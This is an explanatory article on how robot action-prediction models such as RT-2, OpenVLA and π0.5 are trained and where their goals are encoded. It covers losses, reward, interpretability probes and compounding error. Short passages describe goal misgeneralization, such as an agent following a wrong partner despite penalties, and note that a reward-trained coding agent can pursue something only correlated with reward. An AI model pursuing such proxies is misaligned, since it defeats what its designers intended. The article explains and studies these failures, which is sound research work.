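# Action-prediction models in robotics and control: how their goals are encoded

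## What a policy is, and where its goal can come from

An action-prediction model, which researchers usually call a policy, is a machine-learning model that maps observations to the next action. Policies move robot arms, drive cars in simulation and play video games. To build many recent robotics policies, engineers took a language model already trained on text and images and trained it further to produce motor commands.

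A policy predicts the next action, much as a language model predicts the next piece of a text. But the action changes what the policy observes next, so a small error can move a robot into a position that its training never covered. Designers of policies also have more to decide. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, that they must choose what to assume about the environment, what the agent keeps in memory and how to update it as data arrive.

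When people describe a robot as "trying" to finish a task, the description doesn't specify whether someone wrote the goal down, and if so where, or whether the policy learned it from its data.

### Observations, actions and rewards

In LIBERO-Goal, a simulated benchmark, a robot arm at a worktop is given an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove". The benchmark's ten tasks share one scene, so the instruction alone selects the goal (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026, *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*).

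At each step the arm receives an observation $o$, which consists of camera images and its joint positions. The instruction is the goal input $g$. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid o, g)$, assigns a probability to every possible action $a$, such as a small movement of the gripper. A demonstration is a recording of the observation and action at every step while a person steers the arm through the task by remote control. A rollout is one run in which the policy controls the arm.

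A reward is a number that the designers' code computes after each step. The simplest choice here is 1 at the moment the bowl comes to rest on the stove, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. The remaining terms build on it, and *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a software framework for training robot policies by reinforcement learning, gives the standard definitions for a state $s$ of the world:

- the return $R_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$ is the sum of rewards from time $t$ onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1;
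- the value $V(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ if the policy carries on as usual;
- the action-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the arm takes action $a$ first and then carries on as usual;
- the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. With $\gamma = 1$ and a single reward of 1 for success, the value of a state is simply the chance of success from there. Suppose the gripper hovers over the bowl and the policy succeeds from this position 60% of the time. If closing the gripper on the rim raises the chance to 90%, that action has an advantage of +0.3. If knocking the bowl aside lowers it to 20%, the advantage is −0.4. (The arm sees images and never the full state, but a common simplification treats the two as the same.)

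The discount factor is part of the goal that designers specify. Murphy illustrates this with a corridor of three positions and a reward at one end. With $\gamma = 0$, only the last step before the reward has any value, so the agent has no guidance further back. With $\gamma = 1$, a detour is as good as the shortest route. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest route is best, even though the designers put nothing about speed in the reward.

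### One loss for several training methods

Most of the ways to train a policy minimise the same loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a,g)}\big[\, w(o,a)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, g) \,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and the average runs over a collection of observations, actions and instructions. *Offline Imitation Learning Through Graph Search and Retrieval* (Yin and Abbeel, 2024) gives the formula for robot learning as a quantity to maximise, without the separate goal input. The term $-\log \pi$ is large when the policy gives the stored action a low probability. It is about 0.7 at a probability of one half and about 3 at one in twenty. Each training step adjusts the parameters to make the stored action more likely, and the weight $w$ sets how strongly. The methods differ in where the actions come from and in what $w$ is.

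If the actions come from demonstrations and $w$ is 1 throughout, the result is behaviour cloning. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of agents for the strategy game StarCraft II, describes it as similar to training a language model, with recorded moves in place of recorded text. No term in the loss refers to the stove. The policy puts the bowl there because the demonstrators did, and it also copies whatever else they did. Yin and Abbeel stress that a person who operates a gripper remotely often misses and tries again, and that plain cloning can reproduce the misses.

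Filtered cloning sets $w$ to 1 for the actions worth copying and to 0 for the rest. The filter can apply to whole rollouts or to single actions. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) ran the robot policy π0.5 thirty times on each task and retrained it on its successful runs. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) compares its method with one that keeps only the actions with a positive estimated advantage. Yin and Abbeel link similar moments from different demonstrations into a graph to measure how many steps each moment is from success. In the simplest version of their method, only the action on the shortest path keeps its weight. The version they tested on robots uses graded weights and raised success rates by 10% to 30% over the methods they compared it with.

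Filtering leaves fewer examples to train on. The StarCraft researchers found that using a smaller set of games hurt generalisation, so they first cloned all the games and then fine-tuned on top-tier games alone. Advantage-weighted regression is a softer option that sets $w = \exp(A)$, so good actions count for more but poor ones still count a little.

Reinforcement learning takes the actions from the policy's own rollouts and sets $w$ to the advantage. Murphy derives this from the aim of maximising the expected return $J(\theta)$. The probability of a whole rollout is a product of two kinds of factor, the policy's choices and the world's responses to them. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the world's responses drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. What remains is the gradient of the log-probability of each action, multiplied by the return of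 the rollout. Two changes then reduce the noise. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so only the later ones need to count. Subtracting the value $V(s)$ leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions in a state always sum to 1. The result is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^{k-1} A(s_k,a_k)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\Big]$$

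This matches the weighted loss with its sign reversed if the weight includes the discount $\gamma^{k-1}$ and stays fixed during each differentiation step.

Unlike the weights in cloning, an advantage can be negative, and then training makes the action less likely. This lets a policy learn from its failures, but there is a risk that repeated training on the same stored negative example will lower the logarithm of its probability indefinitely, because that logarithm has no lower limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on language models, notes that dropping the negative examples keeps the objective bounded and training stable, and leaves a form of supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward.

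The formula works for different kinds of output. Some robot policies output movements as tokens, as a language model outputs words, which makes $\log \pi$ easy to compute. Others generate smooth movements using flow matching, for which nobody can compute the probability exactly. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* includes a variant that applies the weights to the flow-matching loss instead.

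### What reward does to the network

Reward enters these methods only through $w$, the weight on each training example. Doubling an example's weight doubles its contribution to the gradient without changing that contribution's direction. The network takes an observation and an instruction and outputs an action, so it neither receives nor predicts the reward. Deleting the reward code after training would not change how the arm moves.

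Reinforcement learning usually involves a second model that estimates value, the expected future reward. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) uses a separate network for this, and the policy can act without it. Murphy notes that the policy and the value model often share one network with separate outputs, in which case the shared part is bound to contain some information about expected reward. So a trained policy need not store its reward, though it may well contain related information.

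*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay posted by TurnTrout on the AI Alignment Forum, builds on this mechanism to argue that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. An agent rewarded for putting trash in a bin gets better at spotting and moving trash, and nothing in that process requires it to care about the reward signal. The essay grants that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, but argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training scene, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

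The essay's author later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that work without a model of the environment. Some other algorithms are proven to converge to the policy with the highest reward, but only if the agent in effect tries every option, which the author thinks no real agent will do. The first commenter on the essay accepts that learned policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything, but doubts the particular departures that the author predicts. The mechanical point follows from the formula and is hard to dispute. The prediction about what very capable agents will care about is a conjecture, supported by analogies to people and evolution rather than by experiments.

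### Four sources of a goal

If the reward is not automatically the policy's goal, the goal of the bowl-moving arm could have come from any of four places.

A policy's goal could come from the choice of demonstrations. Someone who records a hundred clips of bowls being placed on stoves, or decides which rollouts count as successes worth copying, has chosen an outcome without writing it as a formula. The goal could also come from the reward, which designers do write as a formula, together with a discount factor that sets how much delayed rewards count.

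The third place a goal can come from is the policy's goal input. The most familiar kind is an instruction, but a designer can also give the policy a target return, or weights that set how much each part of the reward counts. The same trained network can then be used for different goals on different runs.

The last source is a regularity that the policy happened to learn in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's parameters can do equally well on all the training data and still behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance, such as its random starting values. If the bowl is the only object ever put on the stove in training, "put the named object on the stove" and "put the bowl on the stove" fit the stove examples equally well.

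Srivastava and Aqlan observed something close to this with OpenVLA, an openly available robot policy built on a language model. In 5 of 24 runs with new combinations of familiar objects and places, it carried out a similar task from its training instead of the one it was given. In one case the instruction named the cream cheese, but the robot put the bowl on the stove.

That case shows the difference between three things that are easily confused because each can be called a "goal". The training objective was to predict recorded actions. The goal input specified the cream cheese. The robot put the bowl on the stove, and if it kept doing so as conditions varied, that outcome would be its learned goal. A learned goal in this sense often matches what the designers intended.

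### A working test of goal-directedness

A single successful run is weak evidence of a goal, since a fixed sequence of movements would also put the bowl on the stove if the bowl always started in the same spot. A working test has to check whether the policy reaches the same outcome by other means when circumstances change, and whether its behaviour changes when the goal input does.

To answer the first question, an experimenter can move the bowl, block the usual path or knock the bowl out of the gripper halfway. To answer the second, the experimenter can leave the scene as it is and change the instruction to "put the bowl on the plate". A policy can pass one test and fail the other. If it recovers a dropped bowl but takes it to the stove whatever the instruction, it has a robust learned goal and ignores its goal input. A policy that switches tasks on command but closes its gripper on empty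 air once the bowl has moved is choosing among memorised movements. Only the first question applies to policies that take no goal input.

The test uses only behaviour, following Shah and colleagues. They call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally or desires it. They also accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour. A useful test therefore changes the circumstances so that the candidate goals require different actions.

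In one of their cases, an agent in a simulated world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could copy the path of an expert partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took the wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around obstacles to follow it, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting. It had learned the goal of following its partner, which the researchers call goal misgeneralization. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. This second failure shows a loss of competence but is little evidence about the agent's goal, so a policy that fails the first question may simply lack the skill that the new situation requires. Formal measures of goal-directedness also exist, but both questions can be answered with rollouts alone.

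### Probes, patching and steering

A policy's behaviour can show that it has a goal without showing where the network encodes that goal. To find out where, researchers examine the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

A linear probe tests whether a piece of information can be read from a policy's activations. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) applies a probe to π0.5 that computes $\phi(z) = v^\top z + b$. This multiplies each number in the activation $z$ by a fixed coefficient, then adds the results and a constant. Researchers fit the coefficients on examples with known answers. To find the goal in OpenVLA, Srivastava and Aqlan labelled every step of a run with the task that the robot went on to complete, then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from one layer's activations. Neither training nor using the probe changes the policy.

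Activation patching is an intervention on the network's activations. The experimenter runs the policy twice on the same camera image, once with "put the bowl on the stove" and once with "put the bowl on the plate". The experimenter then copies the activations at one layer and position from the second run into the first and lets the rest of the computation continue as normal. Srivastava and Aqlan score the effect as $\rho = (\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_c)/(\mathrm{LD}_d - \mathrm{LD}_c)$, where LD measures how strongly the network favours the initial action for the second instruction over the initial action for the first, and the subscripts $c$ and $d$ mark the unpatched runs with the first and second instruction. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it shifted the preference as much as switching to the second instruction would have.

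Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the policy runs. A common way to compute the vector is to take the average activation under one condition and subtract the average under another. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, used pictures with an altered attribute, such as a blue banana, as one condition and the unaltered originals as the other. For the robot arm, the conditions would be two different instructions. Patching copies activations from one run, whereas a steering vector comes from many other examples and should work on scenes not used to compute it.

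Reading and steering are separate properties, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines them separately. A network carries forward a lot of information about its input, but later layers may use only some of it. For example, the colour of the kitchen wall might be perfectly readable from the activations but have no effect on where the robot puts the bowl. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) studies robot policies known as world action models and finds that instructions whose target object is easier to read from the activations also tend to have higher success rates, but it notes that this correlation does not establish causality.

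Interventions have given mixed results. *STAGE* (2026) reports that information about the target object was readable in OpenVLA, and then patched one layer in 100 cases where the target had changed. The action moved toward the one appropriate to the new target in only 37% of cases, and on average it was slightly further from that action than before the patch. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar gap between what could be read and what steering could change in agents that act through text. A non-linear probe predicted well how decided the agent was about its next action, but steering at the same place produced the intended action in just 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal size.

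*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) had more success. It used the probes' coefficients as steering vectors and could change the models' descriptions of road scenes in the expected direction, although the outputs were sentences, not driving commands. A successful edit of this kind is good evidence that the network uses the information the probe reads. A failed edit is weaker evidence that it doesn't, as both *STAGE* and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* caution, because the network may use the same information in a form or place that the edit did not reach.

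## From language model to robot policy: RT-2, OpenVLA and π0.5

OpenVLA, the policy that Srivastava and Aqlan probed and patched, began as a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Further training on robot demonstrations turns such a model into a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

A language model outputs words from a fixed list, but a robot arm needs numbers, so engineers have to choose a format for its commands. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this choice determines both how training encodes the demonstrations and how the robot decodes the policy's output. Engineers can either represent movements as tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes, or add a part to the network that outputs numbers directly.

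### Movements written as tokens

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) took the first option. It started from the vision-language models PaLI-X and PaLM-E and added no new parameters. Each training example contains a camera image, a question about what action the robot should take to carry out an instruction, and an answer written as a string of eight integers. The first integer marks whether the task is finished, the next three give the change in the gripper's position, the three after that give its rotation, and the last sets how far it opens.

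*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a similar scheme without the stop signal, which leaves seven dimensions. For each one, the software finds the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of the training data and divides it into 256 equal bins. The table shows one command at each step of this process, with invented ranges, for an arm moving down towards a bowl.

| Dimension | Range in the data | Command | Bin (0 to 255) |
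|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −20 to 20 mm | 5.1 mm | 160 |
| Sideways | −20 to 20 mm | −2 mm | 115 |
| Up | −20 to 20 mm | −12 mm | 51 |
| Roll | −0.1 to 0.1 rad | 0 rad | 128 |
| Pitch | −0.1 to 0.1 rad | 0 rad | 128 |
| Yaw | −0.1 to 0.1 rad | 0.03 rad | 166 |
| Gripper | 0 (closed) to 1 (open) | 1 | 255 |

In the first row, 5.1 mm lies 25.1 mm above the bottom of a 40 mm range, and 25.1/40 × 256 = 160.6, which falls in bin 160. The policy's full target is the sequence 160, 115, 51, 128, 128, 166, 255. To move the arm, the software converts each bin back to the value at its centre, so bin 160 becomes 5.08 mm. Each position bin is 0.16 mm wide, so the rounding error never exceeds 0.08 mm. Setting the range by percentiles keeps the bins narrow. If the range ran from the smallest to the largest value, a single stray movement of 200 mm would stretch it to 220 mm and widen every bin to 0.86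 mm.

The bins still need tokens. PaLI-X already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, so Brohan and colleagues used those. Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, reserves only 100 spare tokens, so its developers overwrote the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary. Training then uses the ordinary next-token loss, counted on the action tokens only:

$$\log \pi(a \mid o, g) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} \log p(b_i \mid b_1, \dots, b_{i-1}, o, g)$$

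Here $b_i$ is the bin for dimension $i$. This is behaviour cloning with every weight set to 1. The loss ignores how far a wrong bin is from the right one, so it penalises probability on bin 161 as much as on bin 20, although the first is off by 0.16 mm and the second by 22 mm. The OpenVLA team found that performance on real robots kept improving until the model predicted more than 95% of the training tokens correctly. If errors in the seven dimensions were independent, a model with 95% accuracy per token would get the whole command exactly right about 70% of the time.

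Training on web data widened the range of goals that an instruction to RT-2 could express. Brohan and colleagues kept training the model on web images and text alongside the robot demonstrations, and the robot could then place an object on a particular number or icon, which no demonstration had asked for. Its movements still came from the demonstrations, and it gained no physical skills beyond them.

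The starting model also affects how well a policy picks out the object it is told to move. In early trials for *OpenVLA*, the team trained two policies on the same robot data, one built on the vision-language model LLaVA and the other on IDEFICS-1. They did about equally well with one object in the scene. When there were several objects and the instruction named one, the LLaVA policy's success rate was 35 percentage points higher.

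*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) examines how robot training changes a network by interpreting each feed-forward neuron through the tokens it makes more likely. After training, fewer than 25% of these neurons had switched to predicting actions, and many of the others still matched recognisable concepts. Action tokens were most common in the last layer but appeared in every layer, so no single layer marked where understanding the task ended and controlling the arm began. In OpenVLA, boosting neurons associated with "fast" moved the gripper about 28% further on average than boosting neurons associated with "slow", although nothing in training had specified what the action tokens do physically.

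### Movements generated from noise

Writing a command token by token takes time, and delicate tasks need many commands per second. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) presented a policy that avoids this delay by predicting many actions at once and outputting them as numbers rather than tokens. The company Physical Intelligence built π0 and then its successor, π0.5.

An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions that the policy predicts at once, $A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$. In π0, the length $H$ is 50, so a chunk covers one second of movement on a robot that takes 50 commands per second. The robot carries out the first 25 actions, then the policy predicts another chunk from new camera images.

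A module called the action expert generates the chunk. It has its own weights but is part of the same transformer as the vision-language model and can use that model's activations. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) report in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that π0.5 has 300 million parameters in the action expert, 400 million for vision and 2.6 billion for language.

The action expert learns by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an action in small steps. In training, the software takes a demonstrated chunk $a$, draws noise $\omega$ of the same size, picks a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

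$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad \omega \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

As $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture travels in a straight line from the noise to the demonstrated chunk. Its velocity along that line is the derivative with respect to $\tau$, which is $a - \omega$. The expert receives the mixture, the value of $\tau$, the observation and the instruction, and training reduces its squared error in predicting this velocity:

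$$L_{\mathrm{FM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(a^{\tau}, \tau, o, g) - (a - \omega) \big\|^2$$

Wulff and Cangelosi give the target as $a - \omega$. The π0 and π0.5 papers print $\omega - a$, which does not match the interpolation they use.

When the robot is running there is no demonstrated chunk, so the expert starts from pure noise and takes ten steps, each time adding 0.1 times the velocity it predicts. Suppose the right value for one motor command is 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the noise is −0.75. The velocity is then 1, so each step adds 0.1 and the ten steps move the command from −0.75 to 0.25.

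The noise is useful when demonstrators solve the same problem in different ways. If half of them steer left around a cup and half steer right, a network that outputs a single prediction and minimises squared error will learn the average and steer into the cup. In flow matching, the first predicted velocities also point roughly towards the average. As $\tau$ grows, however, the partly formed action leans to one side, and the network's prediction increasingly reflects only the demonstrations on that side, so the random starting noise determines which way the arm goes.

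Like the token loss, the flow-matching loss has no term for the purpose of the task.

π0.5 uses both representations. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, first trained it for 280,000 steps on tokens alone, with a tokenizer that compresses whole chunks, because training on tokens is faster. They then added an action expert with random initial weights and trained for another 80,000 steps on the sum of the token loss and ten times the flow-matching loss. The network's attention pattern prevents the two versions of an action from reading each other.

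For the second stage, the team kept only successful robot episodes below a certain length, which is filtered cloning at the level of whole episodes. The filter favours completing the task and doing so quickly, although the loss includes neither aim.

### How the problem differs from language modelling

These policies take their networks and part of their training from language models. A language model can match a recorded word exactly, but an arm command is a set of real numbers, so a policy's prediction can come close to the demonstrated values but will almost never equal them. Binning hides differences within a bin by treating all values in it as the same.

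The next input also differs. A language model writing an essay gets the text so far plus the word it just added, whereas a robot policy gets new observations of the world, which may have changed in ways the policy didn't predict. For example, a cup can slip or turn out to be heavier than it looks. Chunks delay this feedback, since a robot running π0 at 50 commands per second moves for half a second before the policy gets its next observation.

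Robot policies also have to produce commands quickly. The largest RT-2 model has 55 billion parameters and produced only one to three commands per second, even on a cluster of machines in the cloud. OpenVLA produces about six per second on a consumer graphics card, so an arm moving at 30 cm per second travels 5 cm between commands. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk of commands on the same type of card. That would be too slow for a robot that needs a command every 20 milliseconds if each one were computed separately, but it is fast enough when each chunk covers half a second of movement.

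Robot data is scarce compared with the data used to train language models. *OpenVLA* puts the largest robot manipulation datasets of its time at between 100,000 and 1 million examples, and estimates that the pretrained parts of its own network had learned from trillions of tokens. Its team trained on 970,000 demonstrations and went through them 27 times, while developers of language models usually make only one or two passes through their data. RT-2's demonstrations came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. Black and colleagues trained π0 on over 10,000 hours of robot data. At 50 commands per second, 10,000 hours would contain at most 1.8 billion commands, and neighbouring commands are often nearly identical.

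Developers supplement this data with examples from other sources. π0.5 controls wheeled robots with two arms, but its team had only about 400 hours of data from such robots doing household tasks. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and labelled images from the web.

People write web text for many purposes, such as to inform, sell, joke or deceive, and a language model has to infer from the context which kind of author it is continuing. A robot demonstration usually comes from an operator doing one assigned task. In RT-2's dataset, each recording is labelled with an instruction made up of a verb for the skill and one or more nouns for the objects. A policy cloned from such data therefore has much less variety of purpose to imitate. But if a particular scene always comes with the same task, the policy can learn to infer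 the task from the scene and ignore the instruction, and only separate tests can show whether it does.

### Compounding error

How much a small mistake matters depends on whether the robot can recover from it. Suppose that in situations the demonstrations cover, a policy has probability $\varepsilon = 0.01$ at each step of departing from what the demonstrator would do. A task takes $T = 100$ steps, and each wrong step counts as one error.

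In the bad case, the first mistake puts the robot somewhere unfamiliar and every later step is wrong too. A mistake at step 1 then results in 100 wrong steps, a mistake at step 2 results in 99, and so on, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most $0.01 \times (100 + 99 + \dots + 1) = 50.5$. The classical bound drops the factor of one half and gives $\varepsilon T^2 = 100$, which guarantees nothing because the robot takes only 100 steps. In the good case, the policy gets back on course right after each mistake, and the expected number of wrong steps is $\varepsilon T = 1$.

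Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace the quadratic bound to Ross and Bagnell, who showed in 2010 that environments with only three states can reach it. The best-known remedy is the DAgger algorithm, in which the robot runs its own policy, an expert labels the right actions for the situations the robot reaches, and training continues on those labels. DAgger achieves the linear bound when the expert could recover from any single mistake with little loss of performance, but it requires an expert to be available during training.

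Foster and colleagues then showed that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that RT-2 and OpenVLA use. The classical argument measures the average error per step and multiplies it by the length of the task. Their analysis compares whole runs. For a deterministic expert, $n$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

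$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the highest total reward that a run can earn. The length of the task does not appear. If the only reward is 1 for placing the bowl on the stove, then $R = 1$, and the bound is the same for a task of 1,000 steps as for one of 100. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly.

The result requires that one of the candidate policies match the expert and that the same network act at every step. If the expert sometimes acts at random and each step can earn reward, the shortfall can again grow quadratically with the length of the task. This matters for robots because people rarely perform a task the same way twice. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not increase with task length. Results for generating text were broadly similar but less clear.

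The problem returns in a worse form when actions are real numbers. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that the earlier guarantees assume a policy can learn to match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is feasible for tokens but not for real numbers. They prove that for some control problems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone makes larger errors in operation than on the training data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error that grows by 5% per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps, so 0.1 mm becomes 13 mm.

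This happens even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out when no commands are sent. The proof uses two systems that look alike in the demonstrations but need different corrections. A policy that imitates the expert well has to apply some correction, and whichever one it learns will make one of the two systems unstable. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands at all eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

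π0 and π0.5 commit to several actions at once, and they generate actions from noise, so their randomness varies with the situation. Both features help here, and the theorem does not cover policies that have either one. In the same simulation, a policy that generated actions by diffusion, a close relative of flow matching, did better than plain cloning, and predicting chunks of 4 or 8 actions improved it further. Engineers usually justify diffusion and flow-matching models by their ability to represent several ways of doing a task, but Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that these models help even when the expert has only one.

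The exponential result applies to a worst case built for a proof, and the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments showed no such growth, even though its actions were continuous. Varied data also helps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual path. The π0 team arrived at a similar practice from experience, training the model first on broad data that included mistakes and recoveries and then on carefully selected demonstrations, because a policy trained only on clean runs doesn't learn how to recover.

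### Choosing the subtask in words

A request like "clean the kitchen" takes many minutes and doesn't specify any particular movement. π0.5 handles this in two stages. From the request and the camera images, the model first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate". It then generates an action chunk for that subtask. With $\ell$ for the request and $\hat{\ell}$ for the subtask, Black and colleagues write this as

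$$\pi(a_{t:t+H}, \hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell) = \pi(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \hat{\ell})\;\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

The first factor on the right does not contain $\ell$, so the part of the model that moves the arms never receives the original request. Its goal input is the subtask sentence that the model has just generated. If the first stage outputs "pick up the cup" when the plate should come next, the second stage may still pick up the cup successfully. An observer can see this kind of error by reading the subtask.

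People supplied the examples of good subtasks. Annotators labelled the steps in recordings of longer tasks, and their labels also determined how finely the model divides up its work. Expert users also steered the trained robot through household chores by choosing one spoken-style command after another, and their choices became training data for the first stage. π0.5 therefore learns both what to do next and how to move by imitating people.

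General knowledge from the web matters more for understanding the goal than for moving. Training without web data did not significantly change overall performance on household tasks, but it made the robot noticeably worse at picking up named objects whose category was missing from the robot data.

Besides the division between the two stages, which concerns text, there is evidence of a division inside the network. Grant, Zhao and Wang (*Not All Features Are Created Equal*, 2026) overwrote activations separately in the vision-language part and the action expert of several policies. In SmolVLA, a small open model, they found that the vision-language part selects what to do and the expert produces the movement. They saw similar behaviour in π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5.

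Some systems use separate models for planning and control. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in 2025, a planning model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 reasons about the request, can look things up on the web, and passes each step as a written instruction to a VLA that controls the robot. The VLA still receives its goal as a sentence, but the planner can use information that no demonstration contained, such as the local rules for sorting rubbish.

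### The form of the goal in newer models

Newer VLAs mostly keep the written instruction as the goal input but change how it reaches the module that generates actions. In GR00T N1.7, which Wulff and Cangelosi examined in 2026, this module has 32 layers that alternate between reading the vision-language model's output and processing the actions themselves. By default, it reads the instruction tokens only at every fourth layer. In π0.5, the action expert shares all its attention layers with the vision-language model.

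π0.6, the next model from Physical Intelligence, has a larger action expert of 860 million parameters and blocks the expert's training signal from altering the rest of the network. The goal still arrives as text. A variant that also learns from its own attempts, which *π*0.6* (2025) describes, adds an input based on reward.

World action models, which *Beyond Linear Decodability* studied, predict future images or video together with the actions. Such a model might produce frames of the bowl arriving on the stove along with the commands that put it there. These frames make the predicted outcome visible, but they are an output of the model, and the instruction usually still determines the task. If training always paired a certain kitchen with a certain task, the model could predict video of the wrong outcome, just as an ordinary policy could carry it out, although the frames would make the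 mistake easier to spot.

### Where the contrast weakens

The comparison with language models holds best for a model trained only to continue text. Foster and colleagues treat even this kind of text generation as imitation learning, in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Compounding error can occur in language models as well as robots, because an early wrong word can lead a model into passages unlike anything in its training data.

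Language models that learn to use tools by reinforcement learning are even closer to robot policies. A coding agent runs a command, reads the error message and uses it to choose the next command. Its edits, including bad ones, change the files it will read later. Training rewards the agent for results, such as passing a set of tests, so its aims no longer come only from imitating human authors. Like a robot policy, it can come to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training.

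The remaining differences are mostly physical. A coding agent acts through tokens, can often wait before its next step and can restore an earlier version of a file, whereas a robot arm has to keep moving on time and cannot undo breaking a glass. RT-2 is both a language model and a robot policy, since the same weights answer questions about pictures and control the arm. When the prompt asks for a robot action, the software restricts the model's output to action tokens. For other prompts, the model can answer in ordinary language.

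## Scene or instruction: what selects the task in π0.5 and similar models

When each training scene comes with only one task, a VLA can infer the task from the camera images without using the written instruction. Researchers test whether a policy relies on the images or the instruction by removing or changing the instruction, moving the objects, or editing the network's activations.

### Why imitation can leave the instruction unused

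Suppose the image $o$ determines the instruction $g$ throughout the training data. Then for any policy that uses both inputs, there is another that uses only the image, infers $g$ from it, and produces the same actions on every training example. The two policies therefore have the same token loss and the same flow-matching loss.

More often, the image narrows down the task without settling it. For the token loss, the benefit of the instruction then has an exact value. The entropy $H(a \mid o)$ measures how uncertain the action remains once the image is known, and it equals the lowest loss that any policy can reach from the image alone. With the instruction added, the minimum falls to $H(a \mid o, g)$. The difference is the mutual information between instruction and action, given the image:

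$$I(g; a \mid o) = H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o, g) = H(g \mid o) - H(g \mid o, a) \le H(g \mid o)$$

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to explain why policies ignore instructions. If each training scene has one task, $H(g \mid o)$ is zero and the instruction cannot lower the loss. The ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal share a scene, so if they are equally common, $H(g \mid o)$ is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ at the first image, and the instruction can lower the loss on that step by up to this amount. The benefit shrinks during the run because an arm halfway to the stove already shows which task is under way. If only the first 10 of 100 steps are ambiguous, the instruction helps on a tenth of the training examples.

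With such data, the loss gives a policy no reason either to use a redundant instruction or to ignore it, and a network that started out as a language model may well keep using it. Experiments have found some policies that use the instruction and others that ignore it. Lian and colleagues conclude that such data prevents a policy from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already captures, but this goes too far, because the bound describes the data and not the network.

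De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described this problem in 2019, before VLAs, as causal confusion in imitation learning. In their driving example, a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the light learns to brake when it is on, and drives worse than a policy trained with the light covered up, although it has more information. Both the light and a pedestrian ahead predict braking in the recordings, but only the pedestrian is a reason to brake. Testing which cue the policy uses requires separating them, for example by showing it a pedestrian ahead while the light is off. The equivalent test for a VLA pairs a familiar scene with an unfamiliar instruction.

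### Policies trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues measured how much a policy can achieve from images alone. They built a VLA from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL and a GR00T-style action module, and trained one version with the instructions hidden. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, this vision-only policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the version that received instructions.

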